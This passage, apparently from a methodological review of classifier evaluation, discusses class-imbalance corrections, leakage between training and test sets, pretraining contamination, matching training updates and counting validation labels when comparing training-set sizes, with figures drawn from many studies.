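If the model gives a text a 20% probability of being positive, its odds are 0.25. The corrected odds are 3.17, a probability of 76%, so the answer changes from negative to positive. Lowering the cutoff on the uncorrected probability from 50% to 7.3% gives the same answers. With more than two classes, you multiply each class's probability by its new share divided by its old share, then rescale the results to add up to 1 (*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Prior-Shift Adaptation*, 2021).

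A worked case gives an idea of the size of the effect. Suppose that two models, one trained with 5% positives and one with 40%, have learned exactly the same thing about the texts and are perfectly calibrated for their own training shares. Suppose also that their scores for positives and for negatives form two bell curves of equal width, far enough apart that some cutoff gives the recall of 0.80 and false-positive rate of 0.10 used above. With a cutoff of 50%, they would perform as follows:

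| Positives in training | Recall | False-positive rate | Kappa, 40% test | Kappa, 5% test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.37 | 0.007 | 0.41 | 0.48 |
| 40% | 0.81 | 0.105 | 0.71 | 0.38 |

On the 40% test, the first model finds barely a third of the positives and flags about 153 items per 1,000 when 400 are positive. The correction would turn the first row into the second, raising kappa from 0.41 to 0.71 without any retraining. Each model wins on the test that resembles its training set, so a comparison using only one of these tests would wrongly suggest that one training set had taught the model more. (The expert and crowdsourced sets in Krause and Chang's advertising study also differed in class balance.)

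The correction assumes that the mix of texts within each class stays the same and only the class shares change. *Shift Happens* (2021) contrasts this with concept shift, a change in the relation between text and label, which is generally hard to correct. If two groups of labellers define "safe" and "unsafe" differently, adjusting the odds won't make their labels consistent.

The correction also needs the new class shares, which should come from a separate sample because taking them from the test labels would use the test set to adjust the model. It also carries over any existing error. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) notes that an error in the log odds stays the same size, although the error in the probability may grow. If the model predicts 10% when the correct probability is 5%, the corrected values are 58% and 40%, so the error grows from 5 points to 18.

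*Benchmarking LLMs for Threat Level Determination* (2026) reports something like this under-prediction. Language models fine-tuned on the full, imbalanced training set answered "Low", the most common threat level, in over 90% of test cases. Fine-tuning on a much smaller set, with 111 examples per level, substantially raised macro-F1 for every model.

The number of examples and the class balance changed together, so this result alone doesn't show that less data does better. A random subset of the same size is needed here too. Correcting the predicted odds of the model trained on all the data for class balance might also have produced much of the gain without discarding any examples.

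### The innovation-measurement study

Nowak, Figge and Häussler (2025), in *AI-Based Measurement of Innovation*, varied the size and the class balance of the training set separately. Their first task sorts App Store update notes into seven classes, such as new features, bug fixes and marketing. The second assigns one or more of nine classes to each app review. A co-author and a research assistant labelled 4,000 texts for each task, and 1,000 of these became the test set.

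Nowak and colleagues fine-tuned three sizes of GPT-4.1 and two of Mistral on 100 to 2,000 examples, using one version of the training set with representative class shares and another with balanced classes. The test set kept representative shares throughout, which is a strength of the design. The table shows macro-F1 before fine-tuning and after training on 2,000 representative examples.

| Model | Update notes, before | Update notes, after | Reviews, before | Reviews, after |
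|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 Nano | 0.440 | 0.710 | 0.473 | 0.681 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 0.598 | 0.720 | 0.610 | 0.633 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.657 | 0.715 | 0.664 | 0.706 |
| Mistral Small | 0.501 | 0.644 | 0.571 | 0.646 |
| Mistral Large | 0.586 | 0.694 | 0.620 | 0.637 |

(For Mistral Large on update notes, the study prints 0.607, but the seven class scores it lists average 0.694.)

With representative classes, some of the curves for update notes dipped before reaching these scores. Nano and Mini improved up to 500 examples, declined slightly at 1,000 and peaked at 2,000. At 500 examples, the full GPT-4.1 model scored lower than it had before fine-tuning, then recovered. Both Mistral models scored worse than before fine-tuning until they had 2,000 examples. On both tasks, the curves rose more smoothly and peaked higher with balanced classes.

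The dips are probably no larger than noise. The marketing class has 11 test items and the privacy and security class has 15, yet each counts for a seventh of macro-F1. GPT-4.1's F1 of 0.435 on marketing corresponds to 5 correct answers out of 12 "marketing" predictions. A sixth correct answer would raise it to 0.500 and lift macro-F1 by almost a point.

If the test items are treated as a random sample, each macro-F1 score has a standard error of nearly 3 points, mostly from those two classes. Scores on the same curve share a test set, so comparing them cancels part of that error, but they also differ in their training examples and in the randomness of fine-tuning. Nowak and colleagues report no repeated draws of the training set and no repeated fine-tuning, since their three runs per model repeat only the predictions of a finished model.

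In another of their experiments, macro-F1 varied between 0.710 and 0.748 when they reworded the prompt given to the fine-tuned GPT-4.1 without changing its weights. F1 weighted by class frequency stayed between 0.874 and 0.882, so the rare classes caused most of the variation. A dip described as slight could easily come from the same instability, and single runs would be convincing only if the dip were much deeper.

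The advantage of balanced classes is more believable because it appeared on both tasks and has an obvious explanation, which is that balanced sets contain more examples of the rare classes. A representative set of 500 update notes contains five or six about marketing, while a balanced one contains 71. Four older models, including BERT and RoBERTa, scored zero on the two rarest classes after training on 2,000 representative examples, which would have included about 22 examples of one and 30 of the other. GPT-4.1 scored above 0.39 on both before fine-tuning, presumably because the prompt described the classes.

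However, the balanced curves probably don't show the effect of adding distinct examples. If the classes were as common in the rest of the labelled data as in the test set, the 3,000 update notes outside the test set included only about 33 on marketing, but a balanced set of 1,000 needs 143. The larger balanced sets must therefore have repeated rare examples or fallen short of balance, and Nowak and colleagues do describe oversampling as the way to adjust the training set. If examples were repeated, the number of rows grew faster than the number of distinct texts.

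### Comparing the remedies

Researchers can act on class imbalance before, during or after training. Each remedy leaves something uncorrected:

| Remedy | What it changes | What it leaves uncorrected |
|---|---|---|
| Class weights | How much an error on each class adds to the loss | Probabilities reflect the weights, and the rare class still has few examples |
| Undersampling common classes | Which examples the model trains on | Probabilities reflect the new shares, and the discarded examples teach nothing |
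| Oversampling rare classes | How often the model sees each rare example | Probabilities reflect the new shares, and repeats add no new wording |
| Moving the cutoff or correcting the odds | The answers, after training | The model separates the classes no better than before |

Class weights adjust for imbalance without discarding any examples. For instance, *Automated item evaluation* (2026) trains a DeBERTa model with LoRA to predict whether an assessment question will be accepted or rejected, and weights each class in the loss by the inverse of its frequency. As *Analysis and Comparison of Classification Metrics* (2022) explains, the model's probabilities then correspond to the class shares that the weights imply. With two classes, inverse-frequency weights imply an even split. If only 5% of real cases are positive, correcting the probabilities to match divides the odds of a positive by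 19, so a predicted probability of 90% becomes 32%.

Henning, Hofmann and colleagues (2026), in *How to Estimate Whether You Have Found Several Needles in a Haystack*, measured this drawback by fine-tuning BERT to label news articles by topic, using 103 labels and five seeds per method. Calibration error here is the average gap, in percentage points, between a label's stated probability and how often it applied. Rare labels had fewer than 100 training examples.

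| Training method | Macro-F1 (%, ± s.d.) | Calibration error | Calibration error, rare labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 67.8 ± 0.8 | 7.8 | 8.3 |
| Same extra weight for all positives | 68.7 ± 0.4 | 9.0 | 9.6 |
| Extra weight based on label frequency | 67.2 ± 0.9 | 14.8 | 20.4 |
| Oversampling | 68.7 ± 0.4 | 9.4 | 11.8 |
| Focal loss | 68.7 ± 0.6 | 5.4 | 6.3 |

Focal loss, which gives less weight to examples the model already classifies correctly with confidence, was the only method here that improved both measures. Henning and colleagues conclude that weighting and oversampling improve performance, but the gains are at most 0.9 points, about as large as the variation between seeds, and one of the weightings lowered the score. The damage to calibration is clearer than these gains, especially for rare labels under the frequency-based weights.

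Resampling causes a similar problem outside language models. *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (2026) reviews research on SMOTE, which creates artificial rare-class examples by interpolating between real ones. It cites work on logistic regression in which undersampling, oversampling and SMOTE all led models to greatly overestimate the probability of the rare class, and improved the balance between recall and false alarms no more than moving the cutoff did. None of the 71 empirical studies in the review's collection measured calibration, so this problem could easily have gone unnoticed. *Tipping the Balance* (2026) likewise concludes from a set of clinical prediction tasks that moving the cutoff of a calibrated model can provide many of the benefits credited to resampling.

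The odds correction can undo some of the harm. In *The Hidden Cost of Resampling* (2026), which tested tree-based models, it repaired the probabilities after undersampling but not after SMOTE, because artificial examples change what the rare class looks like as well as how common it is. Extra rare-class texts written by a language model would probably cause the same problem. Undersampling is also risky when texts can have several labels, because deleting texts with a common emotion can also delete the rare emotions in the same sentences (*Fine-Grained Emotion Classification from Mobile App Reviews*, 2026).

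Moving the cutoff is easy and doesn't change the probabilities, but the rule for choosing it affects the results. Baygin and colleagues compared several rules on simulated data with 10% positives, choosing each cutoff on a validation set and applying it to a separate test set. The cutoff with the best validation F1 also had the best test F1, 0.738, compared with 0.695 for the default of 50%. But when missing a positive was penalised 20 times as heavily as a false alarm, that cutoff had the highest total penalty of the five, 473.5 units per 1,000 cases, compared with 274.0 for the lowest. In a comparison of training sizes, every model's cutoff should be chosen by the same rule and on the same validation examples, because otherwise part of the difference between models may come from the cutoffs.

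Nowak and colleagues recommend resampling for customers who fine-tune a proprietary model through its provider, since they often can't change the loss. The evidence that resampling helps large language models is mixed. In *Large Language Models for Detection of Life-Threatening Texts* (2025), oversampling raised the F1 of a classifier using one type of word vector from 4 to 39, but barely changed the results of Gemma, Mistral and Llama-2. In *HealthSLM-Bench* (2025), which trained small language models with LoRA on health data, duplicating rare examples tended to amplify noise and make the models generalise less well. That experiment also grouped examples with the same label in each batch, which is unusual and may have affected the outcome.

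The odds formula may explain why the benefit varies so much. A twelvefold change in the prior odds rarely alters a model's answers when it finds evidence of 1,000 to 1 in most texts, but it alters many of them when the evidence is closer to 5 to 1, as it may be for ambiguous threats. Class balance therefore needs the most care on difficult tasks and on the smallest training sets, where the model has the least chance to learn what separates the classes.

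## Keeping test examples out of the training data

A test score estimates how a model will do on new texts, so the test texts have to be new to the model. If test examples or close variants of them are also in the training data, the model can get some answers right through memorization. This overlap matters especially when comparing training sets, because they usually overlap with the test set by different amounts, which raises one score more than the other.

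### Kinds of overlap

The simplest kind of leak is an exact copy of a test example in the training set. DailyDialog, a public collection of everyday conversations, has 1,000 test dialogues, and *Information-Matched Auditing of Conversational Emotion-Shift Forecasting* (2026) found 134 of them word for word in the training set. Copies are even more common where people write the same thing repeatedly. *Spend Classification Without Leakage* (Gupta, 2026) studied 1.26 million purchase lines from state agencies in California and Washington, each labelled with a product code. Agencies keep buying the same items, so after a random split about 61% of the test lines repeated a text from the training set.

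Near-copies differ in a few words, and researchers sometimes make them on purpose. *Leakage-Aware Calibrated Decision-Level Fusion for Mental-Health Text Classification* (Boulila, Varone and colleagues, 2026) uses 262,276 Reddit posts in four mental-health categories. Of these, 113,081 were variants of other posts, made by swapping in synonyms and deleting words to enlarge three of the categories. After a random split, the training set contained the original post or a variant of the same original for 50.2% of the test posts.

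Texts can also be related because they share a thread, an author or a template. An email reply usually has the same topic as the original and often quotes it. In RVL-CDIP, a collection of scanned documents of 16 types, 35.2% of the test documents have a duplicate or near-duplicate in the training set, according to *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026). The share is 82% for specifications and 69% for invoices, which tend to follow fixed templates, but only 7% for emails.

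Test data can influence the training set even when the two share no text. For example, a researcher might read the test items that a model got wrong and then label more texts like them, which tailors the training set to that test set. *Data leakage detection in machine learning code* uses the term "multi-test leakage" for a related mistake, using the test set repeatedly to choose a model or its settings. Khan and Misri's study includes a mild case of test data influencing the training set. For one experiment with deliberately wrong training labels, they chose those labels based on which options Laya confused on the test items. They point out that this could only exaggerate the harm from the wrong labels.

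Finally, the language model may have seen the test set during pretraining, which no way of splitting the labelled examples can prevent.

### Which training set benefits

Suppose that 10% of test items each have one near-copy in a pool of 10,000 labelled examples. A model gets 98% of items right if it trained on their near-copy and 80% of all other items right, however many examples it trained on. The true learning curve is therefore flat at 80%. A random subset of $n$ examples contains any given near-copy with probability $n/10{,}000$, so the expected score is

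$$80 + 0.10 \times \frac{n}{10{,}000} \times (98 - 80).$$

| Training examples | Test items whose near-copy is in training | Expected accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.5% | 80.1 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 80.2 |
| 5,000 | 5% | 80.9 |
| 10,000 | 10% | 81.8 |

The model trained on the full pool scores 1.7 points higher than the one trained on the 500-example subset, but the two generalise equally well. The gain from 5,000 to 10,000 examples comes entirely from near-copies of test examples, so it is not a reason to label more.

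The pattern changes when each test item has many relatives. If a test item has $k$ relatives in the pool, a random share $f$ of the pool includes at least one of them with a probability of about $1-(1-f)^k$. In Boulila and colleagues' data, the schizophrenia class had 500 original posts and 34,500 variants, so after the random split a typical test post had about 55 relatives in the training set. A random 5% of that training set would include at least one of them about 94% of the time. Overlap then raises the scores of small and large subsets almost equally, so the curve flattens early and very few examples seem to be enough.

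Near-copies of test items can also raise the score from a small, carefully made training set more than the score from a large one. Say that experts label a batch of 1,000 texts, and a researcher trains a model on half and tests it on the other half. If 20% of the test items have a near-copy in the training half, the model scores 83.6% under the same assumptions. A model trained on 100,000 examples from elsewhere, with no near-copies of the test items, scores 80% even if it is just as good on new texts.

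Choosing training examples by looking at test errors can have a larger effect. A model with 80% accuracy gets 200 of 1,000 test items wrong. Adding near-copies of 50 of those items to the training set would correct about 49 and raise the score to 84.9%. Picking the training set with the highest test score is less harmful but still misleading. If ten subsets produce equally good models, and their test scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of 1 point, the highest score will be about 1.5 points too high on average.

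### Checking for overlap

The first step is to look for exact matches between the test set and the pool. The validation set needs the same check, because overlap there can lead to the wrong settings. Ignoring capital letters, punctuation and extra spaces helps, although it made little difference in Gupta's data, where 55% of the California test lines and 61% of the Washington ones matched a training line character for character. Matching items should be removed from the test set before any training, so that every training size is tested on the same cleaned set. *Information-Matched Auditing of Conversational Emotion-Shift Forecasting* did this with DailyDialog, leaving 866 test dialogues.

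Duplicates within the pool also matter, because 1,000 rows may contain far fewer distinct texts. *Measuring Duplication, Leakage, and Rendering Dependence in Malware-as-Image Benchmarks* (2026), which covers classifiers of malicious programs converted to images, found that accuracy depended on the number of distinct groups of images in the training set, and that adding duplicates did not make up for having fewer groups. A learning curve should therefore count distinct texts rather than rows.

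An exact-match check can miss many near-copies. Khan and Misri removed every test ticket that exactly matched a training ticket, but did not search for near-copies. Generated tickets with the same answer tend to be similar, so some near-copies are likely. Part of the rise in Laya's accuracy could therefore come from overlap, as in the table above, and nobody has measured how much.

To find near-copies, a common method cuts each text into overlapping runs of five words and compares the two sets of runs, $A$ and $B$, by their Jaccard similarity:

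$$J = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}.$$

Boulila and colleagues used MinHash, a fast way to estimate similarity, and flagged pairs that scored 0.8 or more. That threshold works better for long posts than for short tickets. A 20-word ticket has 16 five-word runs, and changing one word in the middle alters five of them. The two versions share 11 of their 21 distinct runs, so their similarity is 0.52 and the pair is not flagged. In a 200-word text, the same change leaves the similarity at 0.95. Short texts need shorter runs or a lower threshold.

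Embeddings represent the meaning of a text as a list of numbers, so comparing them can find pairs of texts that share meaning but not wording. Boulila and colleagues used this as a second check after making a cleaner split. Comparing five-word runs flagged 83 of the 22,380 test posts and comparing embeddings flagged 174, with 80 flagged by both.

A high similarity score doesn't always mean that two texts are copies. *Memorization vs. Generalization* (Elangovan, He and Verspoor, 2021) measured overlap in five public language datasets by finding the most similar training text for each test text and averaging the scores. Its method compared word counts and ignored very common words, so in film reviews it gave "good movie" and "it's still not a good movie" a perfect similarity score. It is therefore worth reading a sample of the flagged pairs, and some just below the threshold.

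Their average also tends to rise with the size of the training set, because a larger set is more likely to contain something similar to any given test text. This is a real benefit of more data if the texts the model will classify in use are just as similar to the training set, but a distortion if only the test texts are.

#### Splitting by group

Similarity checks miss test posts that are related to training posts but share few words with them. In Boulila and colleagues' random split, comparing five-word sequences flagged 29.1% of the test posts. When they traced each variant back to its likely original, they found that 50.2% of the test posts had a related post in training, including 30% of those the first check had not flagged.

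The solution is to put all related texts on the same side of the split. Boulila and colleagues divided the original posts first and kept only the variants of training posts, so the test set contained no variants. Training on the variants still helped a simple word-count classifier, which reached a macro-F1 of 0.748 with them and 0.489 without. But the researchers had to guess which original each variant came from, because the merged file did not record it. Anyone collecting examples should keep the thread, author and source of each text.

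Lucca's study of one person's inbox combined group splitting with nested subsets. Grouping its 722 emails by the thread recorded for each one gives 649 threads. A looser definition, which matches sender and subject, joins fewer emails together and gives 698. Lucca split by the stricter definition, and no thread under either definition had emails in both training and test. The test set had 135 emails from 129 threads, and the pool had 587 emails from 520 threads. Lucca built the nested subsets by adding whole threads, and also kept threads whole when setting aside validation examples.

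#### Splitting by time

In a split by time, the model trains on older texts and the test set contains newer ones. This doesn't remove all repetition, but it shows how much to expect in use. When Gupta tested on later purchases, 52% of the California test lines and 27% of the Washington ones still repeated a text from training. A classifier in daily use would see such repeats too, so deleting them all would make the test harder than the real task. (Topics and wording also change over time, so a lower score on newer texts isn't due to overlap alone.)

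#### Rescoring without the overlap

If training new models is too expensive, researchers can rescore the existing ones on test items that have no relative in the training data. For a learning curve, they would exclude every item with a relative anywhere in the full pool, so that all the models are scored on the same items. In the worked example, both models would then score 80%.

Comparing a model's scores on overlapping and clean test items can also show whether overlap is a problem, because the model and its training set stay the same. *Measuring Duplication, Leakage, and Rendering Dependence in Malware-as-Image Benchmarks* made this comparison on three published splits and found that accuracy was 15.8, 22.0 and 1.8 points higher on the overlapping items.

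A gap in accuracy between repeated and new texts can greatly exaggerate how much overlap raised the overall score. In Gupta's California data, a fine-tuned DistilBERT, a small encoder, classified 54.0% of the repeated texts and 29.6% of the new ones correctly. Its overall accuracy was 43.8%, 14.2 points above its accuracy on new texts. But when Gupta trained the same kind of model on a split that kept identical texts together, overall accuracy fell by only 3.4 points, to 40.4%. One reason is that texts that appear only once are probably unusual and hard to classify in any split. Gupta also notes that grouping identical texts makes the training set more varied, which helps the model.

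Removing overlapping items can change the class balance of the test set, and therefore F1 and kappa. In one of the malware collections, removing duplicates before splitting raised the largest class's share of the test set from 12.9% to 29.4%.

### How far scores fell

Removing overlap between training and test data has lowered some models' scores by less than 1 point and others' by almost 30. Elangovan and colleagues found large drops on AIMed, where the task is to decide whether a sentence describes an interaction between two proteins. A sentence that names several proteins becomes several almost identical examples. Keeping all examples from the same document in the same set lowered the F1 of three models by 13 to 14 points.

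*Domain-informed density extraction for robust mental health classification* reports the largest drop. In the original procedure, the researchers cut long social-media posts into chunks and duplicated examples of rare classes before splitting the data, so parts or copies of the same post could end up in both the training and test sets. When the procedure avoided this overlap, the macro-F1 of XGBoost, which combines many decision trees, fell by 29 points, while that of logistic regression fell by less than 3.

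Other recent studies split by software project or by author. *JavaVulBench* (2026), which covers models that look for security flaws in Java code, compares a random split with one that keeps all code from a project on the same side. In *Early Linguistic Pattern of Anxiety from Social Media Using Interpretable Linguistic Features* (2026), where the task was to recognise anxiety from posts, keeping all of an author's posts on the same side made very little difference.

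A collection of real and fake news articles shows the smallest effect relative to the amount of overlap. *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?* (Verma, 2026) found that 19.4% of its test articles were exact copies of training articles. Removing these, along with a subject field and a news agency's name that revealed the label, lowered the F1 of a simple linear classifier by only 1.2 points. Memorising copies adds little when a model would classify nearly all of them correctly anyway. Here, the two classes came from different publishers with recognisable styles, and 543 labelled articles were enough for an F1 of 0.933.

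| Study and task | Model | Metric | Score with overlap | Score without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elangovan and colleagues, protein interactions | BioBERT | F1 | 77.9 | 64.4 |
| *Domain-informed density extraction for robust mental health classification* | XGBoost | Macro-F1 | 96.0 | 67.0 |
| Same study | Linear support vector machine | Macro-F1 | 83.4 | 63.3 |
| Same study | Logistic regression | Macro-F1 | 68.6 | 65.8 |
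| *JavaVulBench*, security flaws | UniXcoder | F1 | 44.6 | 29.8 |
| Gupta, Washington purchases | Nearest neighbour | Accuracy | 87.5 | 79.5 |
| Same data | DistilBERT | Accuracy | 87.1 | 83.0 |
| Verma, fake news | Linear classifier | F1 | 99.4 | 98.1 |
| *Early Linguistic Pattern of Anxiety from Social Media Using Interpretable Linguistic Features* | Classifier using linguistic features | F1 | About 90 | 89.3 |

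Overlap can change which model looks best. The nearest-neighbour method gives each purchase the code of the most similar training text, so it benefits greatly from copies. It appeared to match DistilBERT on the Washington purchases with overlap, but was 3.5 points behind without it. The linear support vector machine led logistic regression by 14.8 points with overlap and trailed it by 2.5 without. Because the effect varies by model, no standard correction can be subtracted from a published score.

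Copies don't account for all of these drops. A new software project may use different libraries and have different kinds of flaws, so the Java result also reflects the difficulty of an unfamiliar source. In Boulila and colleagues' study, F1 for schizophrenia fell from close to 1 to between 0.62 and 0.77, but the new test set had only 75 schizophrenia posts, so each score is uncertain by about 0.08.

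Gupta also compared the benchmark with practice. In a purchasing product that Gupta develops, software first looks for an earlier purchase with a known code, and a model classifies the purchases that have no match. Reviewers at three organisations accepted 32.4% of 1,084 suggestions from the model. On the benchmark, the best simple classifier had scored 31.9% on new California texts and 45.9% on the whole random test set. The closeness of 32.4% and 31.9% is partly luck, since acceptance rates varied by about nine points between the organisations and their product codes differed from California's. But the 45.9% score would clearly have been too optimistic for these purchases.

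### Test sets seen in pretraining

Pecher and colleagues found that Llama 3 8B, given solved examples in its prompt but no further training, did about as well as fine-tuned models on SNIPS, which contains requests to a voice assistant. The same was true to some extent on TREC, which sorts questions by type. It did much worse on news topics and film-review sentiment. They suspect it did well on SNIPS and TREC because it had seen those datasets in pretraining, but they could not confirm this.

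The pattern alone is weak evidence that Llama 3 had already seen SNIPS. SNIPS has seven clearly different kinds of request, so it may be easy for a model that follows instructions. The news and film-review datasets are also public and widely used, so one would expect Llama 3 to have seen them too.

If a prompted model has been trained on the test set, its score is too high, and a fine-tuned model needs more labelled examples to overtake it than it would on new texts. The published break-even point is therefore too high. If the model being fine-tuned has already been trained on the test set, its learning curve is too flat. Suppose it has memorised 30% of the test items and gets 98% of those right at every training size, while its accuracy on the rest rises from 70% with a small subset to 90% with the full pool. The measured accuracy then rises from 78.4% to 92.4%. Training on the small subset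 appears to give 85% of the full-pool accuracy, but on new texts it gives 78%.

It is rarely possible to check test texts against the pretraining data, because most developers don't publish it. The best protection is a test set of texts that have never been public or that people wrote after the model's release. If a model scores lower on these texts than on a public test set for the same task, the public test set may have been in its pretraining data, though the newer texts may also be harder. A company that tests on its own private support tickets is unlikely to have this problem, but the problem may well affect any break-even point or learning curve it takes from a public benchmark.

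## Matching training steps and counting validation examples

If the number of passes over the training data is fixed, a larger training set also means more updates, so a higher score could come from the extra examples or the extra updates. A "500-example" result may also depend on another 1,000 labels in the validation set that aren't included in the count.

### Twelve updates or 160

A run that makes $E$ passes over $n$ examples, with $b$ examples per update, takes

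$$U = E \times \lceil n/b \rceil$$

updates, where the brackets mean rounding up. With 64 examples per update, Khan and Misri's four passes gave the smallest training set only 12 updates, compared with 160 for the full pool.

To separate the two effects, they retrained Laya on two of the small subsets for about as many updates as the full pool gets:

| Training examples | Passes | Updates | Accuracy (%) | Calibration error (points) |
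|---|---|---|---|---|
| 143 | 4 | 12 | 74.3 | 6.7 |
| 143 | 54 | 162 | 76.2 | 20.6 |
| 564 | 4 | 32 | 78.7 | 5.3 |
| 564 | 20 | 160 | 80.6 | 13.1 |
| 2,818 | 4 | 160 | 86.9 | 7.0 |

The extra updates added 1.9 points at both sizes, which closed 15% of the gap to the full pool at 143 examples and 23% at 564. Neither gain is statistically significant. McNemar's test, which uses only the test items that exactly one of the two models got right, gave p-values of 0.145 and 0.130, meaning that two equally accurate models would differ by at least this much about one time in seven or eight.

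The test accounts for random variation in the choice of test items but not in training, and Khan and Misri ran each control with only one seed. At 564 examples, an ordinary four-pass run with a different seed scored 80.9%, slightly more than the 20-pass run, so the control can't establish that extra updates help.

It can't rule out a useful gain either. The p-values imply a 95% interval of about -0.6 to +4.4 points for each difference, and 4.4 points would be over half the gap at 564 examples. Khan and Misri conclude that longer training closes at most a quarter of the gap, but that is true only of the two gains they measured.

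The control is more informative about the curve as a whole. With 143 examples and the same number of updates, Laya still scored 10.7 points lower than with the full pool, a gap far larger than the differences between seeds. Having too few updates therefore probably explains only a small part of the rise. The learning rate could still account for some of the remaining gap, because Khan and Misri used the same rate for 54 passes as for four.

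Longer training also made the stated probabilities much less reliable, as the last column shows. This is probably because raising the probabilities of the training labels keeps lowering the loss even after the model classifies those examples correctly. Someone who uses the probabilities to decide which tickets a person should check might reasonably prefer the shorter run.

### Runs that fail for lack of updates

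Too few updates can also make a run fail, meaning that the model does no better than always giving the most common answer. In *On the Stability of Fine-tuning BERT*, Mosbach, Andriushchenko and Klakow (2020) fine-tuned BERT-large on 1,000 training examples from each of three datasets, using 25 seeds. Three passes over the examples took about 190 updates, and many more runs failed than with the full datasets.

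They then trained on the same 1,000 examples for as many updates as the full dataset would get. That is about 690 updates for the smallest dataset and 19,600 for the largest, by the formula above. For the largest, this means about 300 passes over the 1,000 examples. Only one run failed across all three datasets, and the variation between seeds returned almost to its original level. Scores were still lower than with the full data, as expected with fewer examples.

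Failed runs can make a learning curve too steep. If a fifth of the runs on a small training set fail and score 50%, while the rest score 85%, the average is 78%. More updates could raise it to 85% without any new labels.

For small datasets, Mosbach and colleagues recommend 20 passes with a low learning rate, plus a correction that reduces the size of the earliest updates. On RTE, with about 2,500 training examples, this raised mean accuracy from 50.9% to 67.3%. The usual three-pass recipe also lacked the correction, so longer training accounts for only part of the gain. Mosbach and colleagues saw no drop in accuracy even when the training loss was almost zero, but Khan and Misri's results are a reason to check calibration too.

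### The same 768 updates at every size

In *Fine-Tuning Without Gradients?*, Uddin, Farazi and colleagues (2026) matched the number of updates across a much wider range of sizes. They mainly studied classifiers that need no updates, using formulas to calculate the classifier's weights directly from the outputs of a frozen RoBERTa-large. For comparison, they fine-tuned the same encoder in three ways, always for about 768 updates of 32 examples.

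The experiments used 1,024 validation examples to choose between two learning rates and to select the best checkpoint, or saved version, of each model. The best checkpoint could come from early in the run, so 768 is an upper limit on the number of updates it received.

The table averages their per-dataset results over the ten development datasets they tested at every size. Prompt-based fine-tuning trains the model to fill in a blank in a written prompt.

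| Training labels | Passes | Training + validation labels | Full fine-tuning (%) | LoRA (%) | Prompt-based fine-tuning (%) | Closed-form classifier (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 384 | 1,088 | 87.01 | 87.64 | 91.44 | 90.96 |
| 128 | 192 | 1,152 | 90.10 | 90.59 | 92.45 | 91.94 |
| 512 | 48 | 1,536 | 92.79 | 93.01 | 93.45 | 93.40 |
| 2,048 | 12 | 3,072 | 93.95 | 93.87 | 94.29 | 94.29 |
| 8,192 | 3 | 9,216 | 94.35 | 94.29 | 94.79 | 94.70 |

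(Five of the ten datasets had fewer than 8,192 training examples. For those, the last row uses all the examples available, with enough passes to keep the number of updates similar.)

Full fine-tuning gained 7.3 points between the first row and the last, and nearly four fifths of that gain came by 512 labels. Differences in the number of updates can't explain this rise. The closed-form classifier is a second check because it has no training length to vary. It gained 1.3 points between 512 and 8,192 labels, close to the 1.6 points full fine-tuning gained over the same range.

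The curves were steeper on six other datasets, most of which have between 5 and 14 classes. Full fine-tuning on these datasets averaged 70.2% with 512 labels and 74.3% with 8,192 (or all available examples), so the near-plateau in the table isn't necessarily typical.

### Validation labels are part of the cost

The validation set in this study is twice the size of the 512-example training set and 16 times the size of the smallest one. Going from 512 to 8,192 training labels is a sixteenfold increase, but the total number of labels, including validation, rises only sixfold. Doubling the training labels from 64 to 128 raises the full fine-tuning score by 3.1 points and increases the total number of labels by 6%.

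Someone with 1,088 labels would be unlikely to train on only 64 of them. Training on 512 and keeping 576 for validation should raise the accuracy of full fine-tuning from 87.0% to about 92.8%, though the smaller validation set would make the choice of settings slightly less reliable. Someone with only 64 labels can't expect 87.0%, because that result also depends on the validation set.

Uddin and colleagues point out that their methods use more labelled data than the stated sizes suggest, and they ran a separate experiment with 16 training and 16 validation examples per class, or 64 labels in total for two-class film-review sentiment. With these labels, full fine-tuning scored 77.2%, compared with 86.1% from 64 training labels plus the large validation set. The validation labels explain only part of the difference, because the second run also had twice as many training examples and used a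 slightly different training recipe.

The argument for counting these labels goes back to Perez, Kiela and Cho (2021), in *True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models*. They examined ADAPET, a fine-tuning method that had achieved leading results from 32 labelled examples per task. Its developers had used validation examples to choose the stopping point and the share of words to hide during training, and Perez and colleagues compared ways of making those choices from 16 combinations:

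| How the settings were chosen | Average score over eight tasks |
|---|---|
| Best on the benchmark's validation data | 77.2 |
| At random | 73.9 |
| Cross-validation on the 32 examples | 73.0 |

Cross-validation repeatedly trains on most of the examples and tests on the rest. With 32 examples, choosing settings this way did no better than choosing them at random. The score of 77.2 is somewhat inflated, because the same validation data was used to choose the settings and to compute the score. But the 3.3-point advantage over random settings came entirely from labels outside the 32. A preliminary analysis suggested that finding better-than-average settings takes several thousand examples.

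Perez and colleagues recommend counting every labelled example that influenced any decision about the method, including how to word a prompt. They also argue that researchers should compare a method tuned on a large validation set with ordinary training on the training and validation examples combined.

The alternative is to fix the settings in advance and train on all the labelled examples. Khan and Misri did nearly that. They used the training program's default settings and counted the calibration examples in their totals.

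### Which comparison to run

Suppose a researcher wants to compare training on 500 examples with training on 100,000, using 32 examples per update. Three passes take 48 updates on the small set and 9,375 on the large one. If both models instead train for 768 updates, the first makes 48 passes over the small set, but the second uses only 24,576 examples, about a quarter of the large set. If the two models then tied, the researcher still wouldn't know whether the other 75,000 examples help.

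| Comparison | Question it answers | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Equal passes | What will this fixed recipe gain from more data? | The small set gets too few updates |
| Equal updates | Do more distinct examples help when the amount of training is the same? | The small set repeats many times, or the large one never gets a full pass |
| Separate tuning at each size | What is the best result this many labels can give? | The search uses extra labels, or is more thorough at one size |

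Training for the same number of passes over the data at every size suits someone who will use a fixed default recipe however much data they have. For deciding how many examples to label, it is usually best to tune separately at each size, trying the same learning rates and the same range of training lengths each time and keeping the settings that score best on the validation set.

Validation examples should count toward each label budget. A budget of 500 might mean 400 for training and 100 for validation. Using the same large validation set for every training set size is fine for measuring the effect of training examples alone, but it makes small budgets look better than they are.

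If tuning at every size takes too much compute, a reasonable compromise is to train for the same number of passes at each and add a control like Khan and Misri's at the smallest sizes, with several seeds.

### Choosing settings on the test set

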